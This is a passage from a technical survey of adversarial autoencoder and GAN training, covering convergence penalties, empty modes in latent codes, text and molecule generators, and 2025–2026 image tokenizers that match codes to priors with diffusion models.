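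The pairing is meant to prevent mode dropping and does not stop the circling. In the two-parameter model, it gives the same linear equations as the ordinary loss. Huang and colleagues proved that training with it can fail to converge when the data approach a single point, and that adding R1 or R2 restores local convergence. *Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) also found relativistic GANs less stable than Wasserstein GANs. Without extra regularization, the relativistic GANs' FID on MNIST averaged 101.8 with a standard deviation of 184.3, so some runs must have failed badly.

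Local convergence still did not guarantee a successful run. Huang and colleagues trained small networks on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three digits. With R1 alone, training diverged for both the ordinary and the paired loss, and varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not stabilize the paired loss. Each time, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. With both penalties, training was stable with either loss.

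The theorem applies only near the solution. Early in training, generated samples lie far from the real ones, where R1 barely constrains the discriminator. For an autoencoder, R1 would act on prior samples and R2 on codes. Codes can start far outside the prior, and the encoder learns from the discriminator's gradient at the codes, so R2 is probably the more important penalty at that stage, though Huang and colleagues tested only images.

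On photographs of faces, replacing the loss in a stripped-down StyleGAN2 lowered the FID only from 12.46 to 11.65. Modern network blocks then lowered it to 7.05, and longer, tuned training lowered it to 2.75. The original StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. The new loss helped mainly by making training stable enough that the networks could be changed.

R3GAN also uses no momentum and no normalization layers. Huang and colleagues note that momentum or normalization often led to training failures in earlier StyleGAN experiments. Similarly, Creswell and Bharath's adversarial autoencoder did not converge with high momentum.

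### Convergence results since R3GAN

Recent theory mostly covers small or idealized games. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that alternating updates converge at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of steps, when the equilibrium lies inside the allowed region. In a pure rotation the current point stays on its loop, so such a guarantee must apply to the running average, which approaches the centre. Many GANs use averaged generator weights for evaluation.

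*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) adds a penalty during training that pulls the generator towards a moving average of its own past weights. The paper proves local convergence on the Dirac-GAN for any positive penalty strength. Because the average follows the weights, the penalty damps the oscillation without shifting the solution, whereas a pull towards a fixed point would shift it.

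*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (2026) derives the exact course of training for a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator as the dimension grows, and gives explicit conditions for stability.

*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) describes adversarial flow models as penalizing the generator for moving samples further than necessary. Many maps can produce the same distribution, and this penalty steadies training by selecting one of them. Reconstruction error cannot select a single map when the prior looks the same in every direction, because rotating all the codes changes neither their distribution nor, once the decoder has adapted, the error.

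Some recent experiments use latent codes, but for a different task. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) trains a GAN in the latent space of a pretrained VAE. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) does the same with codes of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers and applies R1 and R2 at every step. In both, the codes are the real data and the VAE is frozen, so the target distribution is fixed. In an adversarial autoencoder, the encoder changes the codes during training and must also keep them useful to the decoder. El-Geresy and Gündüz did match an encoder's codes to a Gaussian, but with a jammer in place of the discriminator. Their game has a known equilibrium, but that does not ensure that training reaches it.

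The exact penalties require differentiating through a gradient, which takes a lot of computation for large discriminators. *AgentGarten* (2026), which uses R3GAN's loss to train a video renderer, keeps the computation small by freezing most of the discriminator and computing the penalty for its small trainable head. For codes of a few dozen numbers, the discriminator is small, so the exact penalty takes little computation.

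Combining R3GAN's loss with reconstruction has had less success. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from training a network to fill gaps in time series with the paired loss, both penalties, an absolute-error reconstruction loss and a loss on the frequency spectrum. Its discriminator took the completed series as input, not the codes, but its generator, like the encoder of an adversarial autoencoder, was trained with adversarial and reconstruction losses at once.

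## Modes that the codes or the samples miss

After adversarial training settles, the codes may still cover only part of the prior. A GAN has mode collapse, or mode dropping, when its generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training data. In an autoencoder, these terms can mean that the codes leave a hole in the prior, so samples from the hole decode badly. They can also mean that the model misses some of the data, for example by never generating a 7 after training on all ten digits.

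The reconstruction loss guards against missed data by requiring every training image to be recoverable from its own code, so a decoder trained on digits must be able to draw 7s. A GAN's loss has no such requirement. The codes of the 7s must also lie where the prior has mass, or no prior sample will decode to a 7. The discriminator enforces this, since codes outside the prior are easy to detect.

Suppose that reconstruction is perfect and that the density of the codes is everywhere at most C times the density of the prior. If a fraction f of all codes belongs to 7s, the region that holds them has a prior probability of at least f/C. Samples then contain 7s at a rate at least 1/C of their rate in the data.

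The reconstruction loss does not penalize holes, because it evaluates the decoder only at codes. If the decoder can separate codes no matter how close they are, the encoder can pack them all into half of the prior without increasing the reconstruction loss. Adding noise to the codes changes this, as the experiments with text below show.

### A prior with one empty mode

Suppose the prior divides its mass equally between two separate regions, A and B. The codes follow the prior's shape within A but never enter B, so their density is twice the prior's in A and zero in B. The divergences then differ greatly:

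- KL(q||p) is log 2, or 0.69 nats.
- KL(p||q) is infinite, because the prior has mass where there are no codes.
- The equal mixture of p and q has density 1.5p in A and 0.5p in B. The KL divergence to this mixture is 0.29 nats from the codes and 0.14 from the prior, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.22.

The ideal discriminator p/(p + q) outputs 1/3 everywhere in A and 1 everywhere in B. All the codes lie in A, where the output is constant, so they receive no gradient from the discriminator despite its higher output in B. Changing the encoder's loss from log(1 − D) to −log D makes no difference, since both depend on z only through D.

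If the two modes overlap slightly, only a few codes receive a significant gradient. For example, if the prior is an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1) and all codes follow N(−3, 1), the ideal logit has slope 6σ(6z). This slope is about 0.0000001 at the centre of the occupied mode and 3 at z = 0, the midpoint between the modes. Only about one code in 740 lies beyond the midpoint, so most batches of 100 images contain none.

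The critic of a Wasserstein GAN behaves differently. Suppose A is the interval from −2 to −1 and B the interval from 1 to 2, with uniform densities. Half of the codes' mass has to move right, so the ideal critic has slope 1 throughout and pulls every code towards B equally hard. Once the codes have moved a little, the updated critic's slope reverses for the leftmost codes, and the group begins to split. This loss therefore responds to the empty mode, although it lacks the damping that helps training to settle.

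### What the non-saturating loss minimizes

Practitioners usually train the encoder on −log D, for its stronger early gradients. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, derived the divergence that this loss lowers. They start from an identity:

−log D = −log [D/(1 − D)] − log(1 − D).

Hold D at its ideal value for the current codes and average over codes. The gradient of the first part is that of KL(q||p). The average of log(1 − D) has the gradient of 2 JS(p, q), so the second part contributes the same gradient with a minus sign. The encoder's step therefore goes down the gradient of

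KL(q||p) − 2 JS(p, q).

Writing out the densities shows that the whole expression equals 2 KL(m||p), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when the codes match the prior. Arjovsky and Bottou regard the negative sign as an apparent fault because that term pushes the two distributions apart, but this identity makes the fault less serious than it looks.

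The table gives the cost of a hole when the codes follow the prior perfectly on the part that they do fill.

| Share of the prior that the codes fill | KL(q‖p) | JS(p, q) | KL(q‖p) − 2 JS(p, q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | 0.262 |
| 10% | 2.303 | 0.526 | 1.251 |

Leaving half of the prior empty adds only 0.26 nats to the loss, whereas placing even 1% of the codes where the prior has no mass would make the loss infinite. In a GAN trained on images, this asymmetry penalizes fake-looking images heavily and missing modes lightly, which is how Arjovsky and Bottou explain why these networks produce good-looking but incomplete output. In an autoencoder, it penalizes codes outside the prior heavily and regions of the prior without codes lightly, so it helps protect against missing data.

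The result assumes that the discriminator is ideal and that both distributions have densities. The codes from a deterministic encoder have no density if the latent space has more dimensions than the data need.

### A learned prior for sentences

Text is a hard case for both protections. A recurrent decoder can predict each word from the previous ones, so it can generate fluent sentences without using the code. In a GAN that works directly on sentences, the discriminator's gradient cannot pass through the word choices because they are discrete. A discriminator that compares codes instead avoids this problem, because codes are continuous.

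Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, first tried standard Gaussian priors on short English sentences. Their variational autoencoder did not use the code, and their adversarial autoencoder generated the same samples repeatedly. They write that a fixed prior seems too constrained but do not analyse the failure further.

Holes in the code space may partly explain why a text decoder repeats the same output. A deterministic encoder rarely fills a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, so many prior samples land far from any code. An image decoder would produce visible nonsense from these samples, but a recurrent decoder that always picks the most likely next word may fall back on one common sentence. That repetition would look like missing data even though holes caused it.

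Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed prior with a generator network that turns 100 Gaussian noise values into a 300-dimensional code. The encoder is a recurrent network whose last hidden state, scaled to length 1, is the code. The decoder receives this code at every word. Each training iteration has three parts:

1. The encoder and decoder lower the reconstruction loss, −log p(x|z), on a batch of sentences.
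2. A critic learns to give high scores to the encoder's codes and low scores to the generator's. Its weights stay between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits its slope, and it takes five updates per iteration.
3. The encoder lowers the critic's scores for its codes while the generator raises the scores for its own, so the two distributions move towards each other.

The encoder and the generator could satisfy the critic by both producing a single point, but the reconstruction loss prevents this because the decoder could not reconstruct different sentences from the same point. The generator is also a small network, which keeps the codes simple enough for it to imitate.

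A learned prior should have fewer holes, because its generator is trained to produce only points where codes lie. But the generator can miss some of the codes, and then the model never generates the corresponding sentences, however well it reconstructs them.

To check for missing kinds of sentence, Zhao and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from each model, trained a language model on them and measured its perplexity on real sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better. A language model trained on samples that lack some kinds of sentence will give those kinds a low probability, which raises its perplexity. They also ran the reverse test, scoring the samples with a language model trained on real text. This measures fluency but cannot detect missing kinds of sentence.

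| Source of sentences | Perplexity on real text after training on the samples | Perplexity of the samples under a model of real text |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 27.4 | – |
| Learned prior | 82.2 | 44.3 |
| Recurrent language model | 90.6 | 18.8 |
| Plain autoencoder, Gaussian fitted to codes afterwards | 97.3 | 87.8 |
| Fixed prior, adversarial training | 980 | – |

The fixed prior did ten times worse than a plain autoencoder with unconstrained codes. The learned prior corrected this and also beat the ordinary language model on the first measure, but only by about 0.1 nats per word. Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. The language model's samples were far more fluent.

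The learned prior also smoothed the space around each code. Zhao and colleagues swapped words in a sentence, encoded the result and measured the decoder's loss on the original sentence, which is higher when the decoder gives that sentence a lower probability. With no swaps, the plain autoencoder had a loss of 1.06, against 2.19 for the model with the learned prior. After one swap, the plain autoencoder's loss was higher, at 4.51 against 4.07, and after four swaps it was 9.97 against 7.47.

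In an experiment that rewrote positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa, raising the weight of the adversarial term from 1 to 10 increased the share of successful rewrites from 73.4% to 81.8%, but the rewrites kept less of the original wording. A language model trained on the rewrites also did worse on real text, with perplexity rising from 70.1 to 77.0.

Zhao and colleagues also extended the optimal transport theorem of the Wasserstein autoencoder to text. If the most likely output for a code is not the original sentence, the decoder gave that sentence a probability of at most ½, so the loss was at least log 2. The reconstruction loss therefore limits how often decoding fails. When the codes match the prior exactly, it also limits the total variation distance between the model and the data, which is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. This makes the protection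 against missing data precise. In practice the limit is too loose to help, because a loss of 2.19 nats gives a limit above 3 and the distance cannot exceed 1.

### Noise on a sphere instead of a discriminator

The fixed prior may not have been the cause. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2018) compared plain, variational and adversarial autoencoders and the model of Zhao and colleagues on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. The paper's own models used 100-dimensional codes. Some of its autoencoders scaled each code to length 1 and added Gaussian noise before decoding, with the uniform distribution on the sphere as the prior.

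A plain autoencoder with the same sphere and noise did about as well as the adversarial version, so the discriminator added little, if anything. At a noise level of 0.1, the plain version also covered the data better than the other models, as measured by training a language model on each model's samples. Human raters found its sentences more fluent than those of a recurrent language model. Only the variational autoencoder scored higher, but it reconstructed sentences much less accurately.

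The noise makes the reconstruction loss discourage holes. Two codes 0.2 apart are two noise standard deviations apart, so even an ideal decoder would confuse them about 16% of the time. Two random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, so noise of this size almost never makes them hard to distinguish. On a closed surface, the encoder can keep many codes apart by spreading them over all of it. Scaling the codes to length 1 matters because, in an unbounded space, the encoder could move them further out instead.

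Cífka and colleagues found a trade-off between fluency and diversity across all the models. Samples from the variational autoencoder and some of the spherical models were more probable under a language model of news text than real sentences were. Cífka and colleagues call this a clear sign of mode collapse, and the same models also tended to reconstruct worse. The poor reconstruction is better evidence than the high probability of the samples, because they decoded by always choosing the most likely next word, which makes text more predictable even when the codes cover all the data.

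### Fitting a generator to finished codes

In the model of Zhao and colleagues, training moves the encoder's codes towards the generator's. *Adversarially Approximated Autoencoder for Image Generation and Manipulation* (Xu, Keshmiri and Wang, 2019) removes this pressure by training the autoencoder with no penalty on its codes. A small network then learns to turn 64 noise values into 128-dimensional codes like the encoder's. A critic with a gradient penalty compares the two sets of codes, and its gradient trains only the small network. Another discriminator scores decoded images patch by patch and trains the autoencoder.

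Removing the penalty should help reconstruction, but it leaves the generator solely responsible for coverage. The derivation assumes that the generated codes are a subset of the encoder's codes. It also uses the KL divergence from generated codes to real ones, which penalizes missing codes only weakly. The actual training uses a Wasserstein loss, which does penalize them.

On CelebA, the model had an FID of 4.9, compared with 6.9 for adversarially learned inference (ALI), the joint-discriminator model of Dumoulin and colleagues, and 98.8 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. These numbers do not show that the learned prior was responsible, because the weight on the image discriminator had a very large effect:

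| Weight on the image discriminator | FID | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 88.6 | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 4.9 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 18.5 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 22.2 | 0.039 |

With the image discriminator almost switched off, the model was only slightly better than the Wasserstein autoencoder. That baseline was weak, since Tolstikhin and colleagues had reported much lower FIDs for both their versions, though with different preprocessing.

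Xu and colleagues write that their model captures the most modes, but they don't report how many. On about 9,000 photographs of flowers, its reconstructions were faithful but its samples were unrealistic, with an FID of 103.5 against 80.8 for ALI. This suggests that the generator had not learned the distribution of the codes.

### Counting modes on rings and grids

Counting modes requires data whose modes are known. Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017), in *VEEGAN*, used eight Gaussians on a ring, 25 on a grid and ten 700-dimensional Gaussians placed in a space of 1,200 dimensions. They were testing a GAN with an additional network, the reconstructor F, which maps data to noise vectors. Training pushes F to map the real data to a standard normal and also to invert the generator G, by lowering the average of

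‖z − F(G(z))‖².

G and F form an autoencoder for noise vectors instead of images, in which G maps noise z to a sample and F maps the sample back to noise. Suppose the data have two modes, and F sends the left one to negative numbers and the right one to positive numbers. If G produces samples only from the left mode, F(G(z)) is negative even for positive z. The average squared error between z and F(G(z)) is then at least ½, however flat the discriminator's output is. The gradient of this error reaches G through F and pushes G's outputs for positive z towards the right mode.

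The table gives the average number of modes found over five runs, then the percentage of good samples, meaning those close to the centre of a mode. The last column is for StackedMNIST, whose modes are its 1,000 combinations of digits. The unrolled GAN trains its generator against a discriminator that has taken five further steps.

| Method | Ring (8 modes) | Grid (25) | 1,200 dimensions (10) | Stacked digits (1,000) |
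|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 1 (99.3%) | 3.3 (0.5%) | 1.6 (2.0%) | 99 |
| ALI | 2.8 (0.13%) | 15.8 (1.6%) | 3 (5.4%) | 16 |
| Unrolled GAN | 7.6 (35.6%) | 23.6 (16%) | 0 (0%) | 48.7 |
| VEEGAN | 8 (52.9%) | 24.6 (40%) | 5.5 (28.3%) | 150 |

VEEGAN found the most modes in every test, but the criterion was lenient, since one good sample was enough for a mode to count. ALI's 2.8 modes on the ring came from about three good samples out of 2,500 (0.13%). On the ring and the grid, about half or more of VEEGAN's samples fell between the modes, whereas a perfect model would have 98.9% good samples. On the stacked digits, even VEEGAN missed 85% of the combinations.

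The baselines' results also depend heavily on settings. Srivastava and colleagues note that an ordinary GAN can recover all 25 modes of the grid with suitable parameters, and the GAN that Dumoulin and colleagues trained found about three times as many modes as the one in this comparison. VEEGAN ran with default settings, so its lead suggests it is less sensitive to tuning.

With the noise error replaced by a pixel error on reconstructed images, which is closer to an adversarial autoencoder, the model produced no meaningful CIFAR-10 images at any weight. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general, because the networks were small and the discriminator judged images and codes jointly.

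The corresponding loss for an adversarial autoencoder would compare a sample of the prior with the code obtained by decoding the sample and encoding the result. It would train the decoder inside the holes, which ordinary reconstruction never does, but it would not by itself make the images decoded from them look like data.

### Molecules

Molecules allow stricter tests than images, because software can check whether an output is a possible molecule. *Molecular Sets (MOSES)* (Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues, 2020) provides a benchmark with 1,584,664 training molecules, written as strings of characters that name the atoms and bonds. Each model generates 30,000 strings. Validity is the fraction that describe chemically possible molecules, uniqueness is the fraction of distinct ones among the first 1,000 or 10,000 valid molecules, and novelty is the fraction that are absent from the training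 set. The Fréchet ChemNet distance (FCD) is computed like the FID, but with a network trained to predict the biological activity of drugs.

For every baseline, Polykovskiy and colleagues searched over architectures and kept the one with the best FCD. The adversarial autoencoder had a validity of 0.937 and the variational autoencoder 0.977, and uniqueness was close to 1 for both. An invalid string may come from a hole in the code space or from a decoder that makes mistakes everywhere. Comparing the validity of samples with that of reconstructions would help to tell these causes apart.

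Uniqueness is a weak test of coverage. If a model copied training molecules at random, about 99.7% of 10,000 samples would be distinct. If it copied from only a tenth of the training set, 96.9% would still be distinct. The benchmark's scaffold similarity is more sensitive to gaps in coverage because it compares how often each scaffold (a molecule's ring systems and the links between them) appears in the generated and the real molecules. It falls when a model rarely produces a common scaffold.

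LatentGAN, the model in *A de novo molecular generation method*, trains a GAN on the codes of an already trained autoencoder, much as Xu and colleagues did for images. Its FCD and its fragment and scaffold similarities were comparable to or better than those of the adversarial autoencoder, but its molecules were slightly less similar to their nearest neighbours in the test set.

In the LatentGAN comparison, the variational autoencoder's output also overlapped strongly with the training set, with low novelty and high scores on most other measures. Copying explains the low novelty better than mode collapse, the paper's interpretation, because a collapsed model would lose uniqueness and scaffold similarity, while a model that memorizes its training data can keep both. Polykovskiy and colleagues also treat low novelty as a sign of overfitting.

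Researchers still use the benchmark, although the strongest recent models generate molecules as sequences, without a prior on codes. *A Comprehensive Benchmarking Platform for Deep Generative Models in Molecular Design* (2025) analyses its trade-offs between novelty and validity and between diversity and fidelity to the data. Fidelity can also conflict with novelty. *VeGA*, a generator for drug-like molecules, produced a higher share of novel molecules than a competing model, S4 (93.6% against 88.1%), but matched the data less closely (FCD of 0.184 against 0.0).

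*Beyond Flat Walks* (November 2026) found a similar pattern. Its four ways of writing molecules as hierarchical sequences cut the FCD of an earlier method by more than 62%, but novelty fell from 0.990 to between 0.950 and 0.971. It also scored the novel molecules separately, so that copies of training molecules could not improve that score.

These benchmarks evaluate decoded samples, so they cannot locate a hole in the code space. A test on the codes could, but Das and Chaudhari's results for LeJEPA suggest that it would need large batches.

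## Image tokenizers of 2025 and 2026: diffusion models in place of the discriminator

Most current image generators sample codes with a diffusion model instead of drawing them from a simple prior. A diffusion model is a network that turns noise into samples through many small denoising steps. Designers first train an autoencoder, called the tokenizer, then freeze it and train the diffusion model on its codes. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, a typical tokenizer outputs a 16 by 16 grid with 32 numbers at each position, or 8,192 numbers in all.

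Tokenizers usually multiply the KL penalty of the variational autoencoder by about one millionth, because larger weights often make the model collapse. At that weight, moving one coordinate of a code from 0 to 10 raises the loss by only 0.00005, so the penalty barely controls the aggregated posterior. Sampling still works because the diffusion model learns whatever distribution the codes have, much as the small generator of Xu and colleagues did for finished codes. But some distributions are harder to learn than others, and the reconstruction loss does not push the encoder toward an easy one.

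The prior therefore now serves to give the codes a shape that the diffusion model can learn quickly, and the finished system does not sample from it. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (Ye, Pei and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMVAE, a tokenizer that can match its codes to any prior from which samples are available, and uses it to compare priors.

### Two diffusion models and an encoder

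A diffusion model trains on codes mixed with noise. For a code z, standard normal noise ε and a noise share t between 0 and 1, a common mixture is

zₜ = (1 − t) z + t ε.

The network receives zₜ and t and learns to predict ε − z. If its prediction is v, then

∇ log qₜ(zₜ) = −(zₜ + (1 − t) v)/t,

where qₜ is the distribution of the noisy codes. This gradient of the log density is the score. Huszár's denoiser of 2017 gave the same quantity for one small amount of noise, and a diffusion model gives it for every amount.

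Ye and colleagues first train a diffusion model on samples of the prior and freeze it. This is the teacher. A second diffusion model, the student, follows the codes as they change. Training then combines three updates:

1. The reconstruction update moves the encoder and decoder to lower the reconstruction loss.
2. The student update trains the student on the current codes, with the encoder held fixed.
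3. The matching update adds noise to each code, evaluates both scores at the noisy point, and moves the encoder down the direction wₜ (s_student − s_teacher), where wₜ is a weight for the noise level.

The teacher's score pulls codes towards regions where the prior is dense, and the student's score pushes them away from regions where codes are already dense. The matching update doesn't differentiate through either diffusion model, which keeps it practical for networks with several hundred million parameters.

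*Learning Discrete Autoregressive Priors with Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (Zheng, Luo and Hu, 2026) shows that this direction is the gradient of KL(q||p) with respect to the position of a code. The adversarial autoencoder can follow the same direction, because its ideal discriminator has the logit log p(z) − log q(z), whose gradient is the teacher's score minus the student's at zero noise. The new method estimates the two scores separately, each with a model trained on samples from one distribution, so no network has to learn a ratio of 10¹⁹ from a classification loss.

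Training still alternates, because the student has to keep up with the encoder. Suppose the codes follow N(a, 1), the prior is N(0, 1), and the student only has to estimate the codes' mean, with current estimate b. If the student learns r times as fast as the encoder, then

da/dt = −b
db/dt = r(a − b).

Codes that start too far to the right overshoot 0, because the student still places them to the right of 0 when they reach it. But the student's estimate always moves towards the true mean, which damps the motion for any positive r, and above r = 4 the codes no longer overshoot. With a discriminator, the damping vanishes as the samples bunch together. This is only an illustration, but it suggests why Ye and colleagues update the student five times for each encoder update.

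A student that lags behind the encoder also distorts the objective. Zheng and colleagues show that the encoder then minimizes KL(q||p) − KL(q||q_student), which it can lower by moving codes to regions the student has not yet learned. The encoder in adversarial variational Bayes can lower its loss in the same way when its discriminator is out of date.

### Why the comparison uses many noise levels

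In the earlier example, the prior was an equal mixture of N(−3, 1) and N(3, 1), all codes followed N(−3, 1), and an ideal discriminator gave almost no gradient. The score difference without noise also gives almost no gradient. Adding noise to both distributions brings the two modes closer together relative to their width, which restores the gradient. The table gives the push towards the empty mode on a code at the centre of the occupied one, before weighting.

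| Noise share t | Push towards the empty mode |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |

At t = 0.8, the noisy modes lie at −0.6 and 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, so they overlap heavily and merge into a single hump. Codes spread out as one broad Gaussian, N(0, 10), would look almost the same at this noise level, so high noise cannot separate the codes into two groups. Separating them requires low noise, which works only once some codes have reached the second mode.

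Ye and colleagues describe the choice of noise level as a dilemma. Large noise hides the fine differences between the distributions and leaves weak gradients, while small noise, when the distributions are far apart, produces large, erratic gradients that destabilize training. They sample t uniformly by default, but gradually narrowing the range from the full interval to its lower half improved the generation FID slightly, from 13.1 to 12.7.

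### What happens with only one of the two scores

In a two-dimensional test, Ye and colleagues compared the score difference with several alternatives. One, which other researchers have used under the name "flow prior", follows only the teacher's score. With this method, the codes gathered in a few modes of the prior and left the rest empty.

A Gaussian shows the cause. If the prior is N(0, 1), its score is −z, so every code moves towards 0 no matter how the codes are spread. If the codes follow N(0, v), subtracting the student's score gives

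−z + z/v = z (1/v − 1),

which moves codes outwards when v is below 1, inwards when v is above 1, and not at all when v = 1. The student supplies the entropy term of the KL divergence, which keeps the codes from gathering at the peaks of the prior.

A second alternative drops the teacher and trains the encoder to make its codes easy for the student to denoise. In the test, the codes contracted to one or a few points, a worse collapse than with the teacher alone. In a full autoencoder, the reconstruction loss would prevent this, since the decoder needs different codes to reconstruct different inputs, but it would not stop the codes from shrinking. For codes following N(0, v), the lowest possible denoising loss is v/(t² + (1 − t)²v). At t = ½, this falls from 2 to 0.04 when the codes shrink tenfold from unit variance, and the decoder can undo the shrinkage by multiplying them by ten. The method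 therefore also has to fix the scale of the codes.

*SAME* (2026), a music autoencoder, trains a small diffusion transformer on its codes and, after a warm-up phase, backpropagates the denoising loss into the encoder.

Minimizing the squared difference between the two scores was unstable in the same test. Minimizing the difference between the two models' denoising losses matched the prior, but it requires differentiating through the networks. Ye and colleagues show these results only as plots and report no measure of the mismatch.

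### Which prior makes codes easy to generate

The main experiment trained one tokenizer per prior on ImageNet and then a diffusion model on each tokenizer's codes. Four priors come from data: features from DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels; features from a ResNet classifier; text features of image captions from SigLIP; and the half-noised codes of an existing latent diffusion model. The other three are simpler: a standard Gaussian, a mixture of ten Gaussians, and DINO features from only ten of the 1,000 classes.

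The table gives FID computed from 5,000 generated images. This produces higher values than the usual 50,000 images would, so these FIDs are comparable only with one another. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures the pixel accuracy of reconstructions in decibels; higher is better.

| Prior | Generation FID | Reconstruction FID | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO features | 13.1 | 0.81 | 21.8 |
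| ResNet features | 18.6 | 1.46 | 20.9 |
| Gaussian | 26.6 | 0.47 | 27.4 |
| SigLIP text features | 26.8 | 1.63 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary VAE, for comparison | 27.3 | 0.54 | 25.7 |
| Mixture of ten Gaussians | 29.6 | 0.42 | 27.3 |
| Half-noised diffusion codes | 31.8 | 0.60 | 26.9 |
| DINO features, ten classes | 37.9 | 0.29 | 25.6 |

The DINO prior halved the generation FID of the VAE but worsened reconstruction by 3.9 decibels, which corresponds to about 2.5 times the squared pixel error. The Gaussian prior, which Makhzani and colleagues used in 2015, improved generation FID by only 0.7 points over the per-input KL penalty. That gap is too small to support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that constraining the whole distribution is superior, although the Gaussian version also reconstructed better.

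The matching weight λ was 10 for the four data-derived priors and 1 for the other three, on the reasoning that those four were already closer to the images. This difference doesn't explain the success of DINO, because in a separate run with λ = 1 the DINO prior reached 16.7, still ten points better than the Gaussian.

Raising the weight traded reconstruction for generation, up to a point:

| Weight λ, DINO prior | Generation FID | PSNR |
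|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 25.2 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 19.6 |

Changes to the score networks and to the target had smaller effects. Larger networks lowered the generation FID from 13.9 to 12.5. Ye and colleagues also applied guidance, which exaggerates what distinguishes one class from the rest, in the matching step. This lowered the FID to 11.5, but PSNR fell to 19.4. The final recipe uses this strong guidance, so it matches the codes to a version of the DINO features with more distinct classes.

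### How much the matching does

In the final comparison, a 675-million-parameter generator using the DMVAE tokenizer reached an FID of 3.22 after 64 epochs, 1.82 after 400 and 1.64 after 800, all without guidance at sampling time. These results are strong, but several of the accompanying claims need qualifying.

The adversarial autoencoder constrained the aggregated posterior at the level of the whole distribution in 2015, and the kernel version of the Wasserstein autoencoder did so in 2017, although Ye and colleagues write in their conclusion that their framework is the first to do it. Their appendix makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that they are the first to do it with this kind of score matching and a prior whose samples are not paired with the images.

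They also say that adversarial autoencoders train unstably and that their discriminators are too limited for complex priors. The paper does not test this, since neither its main tables nor its appendices include a discriminator on codes. The claim is plausible because the adversarial autoencoders that Rosca and colleagues trained in 2018 with thousands of code dimensions failed on faces. But recent GANs in the latent space of a frozen VAE train discriminators on codes of 4,096 numbers, using gradient penalties that the 2018 experiments lacked. Whether such a discriminator could match 8,192-dimensional codes to DINO features is an open question.

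The starting point matters more. Ye and colleagues freeze a pretrained DINOv2 encoder and train a small network to compress its features to 32 numbers per position, and these codes define the prior. The tokenizer starts from the same encoder and small network, and the student starts as a copy of the teacher. The codes therefore match the prior exactly at the first step, so without guidance the matching update would be close to zero until the reconstruction loss pulled the codes away. With guidance, the update also pushes the codes towards more distinct classes from the start.

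So the best result comes from keeping codes near a distribution they already had, which is easier than moving them to a new one. The recipe describes only this starting encoder. If the runs with other priors also used it, the comparison favored the DINO prior. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that distributions that start far apart are still hard to match and need careful tuning, so the prior acts "more like a regularizer than a complete matching".

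The count of 64 epochs also leaves out much of the computation. The teacher has the same 675 million parameters as the final generator and trains for 400 epochs on ImageNet. Training then continues for 350,000 steps with the student and 250,000 steps of decoder fine-tuning. Someone who trains many generators on one tokenizer saves more computation than this overall, but someone who trains a single generator may not.

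### Holding each code in place

In *AlignTok*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2025) begin the same way, with a frozen DINOv2 encoder and a small compressing network. In the second stage they train everything for reconstruction, but add to the loss the squared distance between each image's current code and its code from the first stage. A third stage refines only the decoder. They dropped the KL penalty because they found it brought no benefit.

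The distance penalty is necessary even though the encoder starts out with good features. Without it, a linear classifier on the codes reached only 9.5% accuracy and the generation FID was 3.05, compared with 35.1% and 2.19 at a weight of 1. Those two FIDs use guidance, so they are not comparable with DMVAE's. Weights of 5 and 10 raised accuracy to about 41% but gave worse images, with FIDs of 2.48 and 2.59.

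AlignTok and DMVAE share a starting point, but AlignTok penalizes each code for moving from its original position, while DMVAE constrains only the distribution, so codes may trade places. Ye and colleagues argue that a point-wise penalty does not account for the overall distribution. In their example, half the codes reach the target and half stay at the positions that favor reconstruction. The average penalty halves, but the codes have split into two separate groups.

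This can happen, but a point-wise penalty limits the mismatch. Pairing each code with its target is a transport plan, so the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is at most the average squared distance within the pairs. If every code sits exactly on its target, the distributions match. Otherwise, small gaps can remain, which a score comparison at low noise could detect.

Matching distributions does not determine which image gets which code. If the codes of all dogs and all lorries were swapped, the mismatch would stay at zero. Ye and colleagues show that images of the same class still form clusters in the DMVAE codes, but the objective does not require this. The clusters may survive because the encoder started with them. This freedom in placing images could also explain why the ten-class prior did worst in the comparison, since the encoder has to fit 1,000 classes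 into the region of ten and can arrange them in any way.

Ramanana Rahary, Dufour and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusable Latents from Structure-Agnostic Distillation*, tested how much of the pairing matters by training tokenizers from scratch with the same architecture and changing only the alignment loss. The scores are FIDs without guidance, for diffusion models trained for 64 epochs.

| Alignment to DINOv2 | Generation FID |
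|---|---|
| None | 9.52 |
| Each grid position to the feature at the same position | 6.04 |
| One averaged vector per image | 5.77 |
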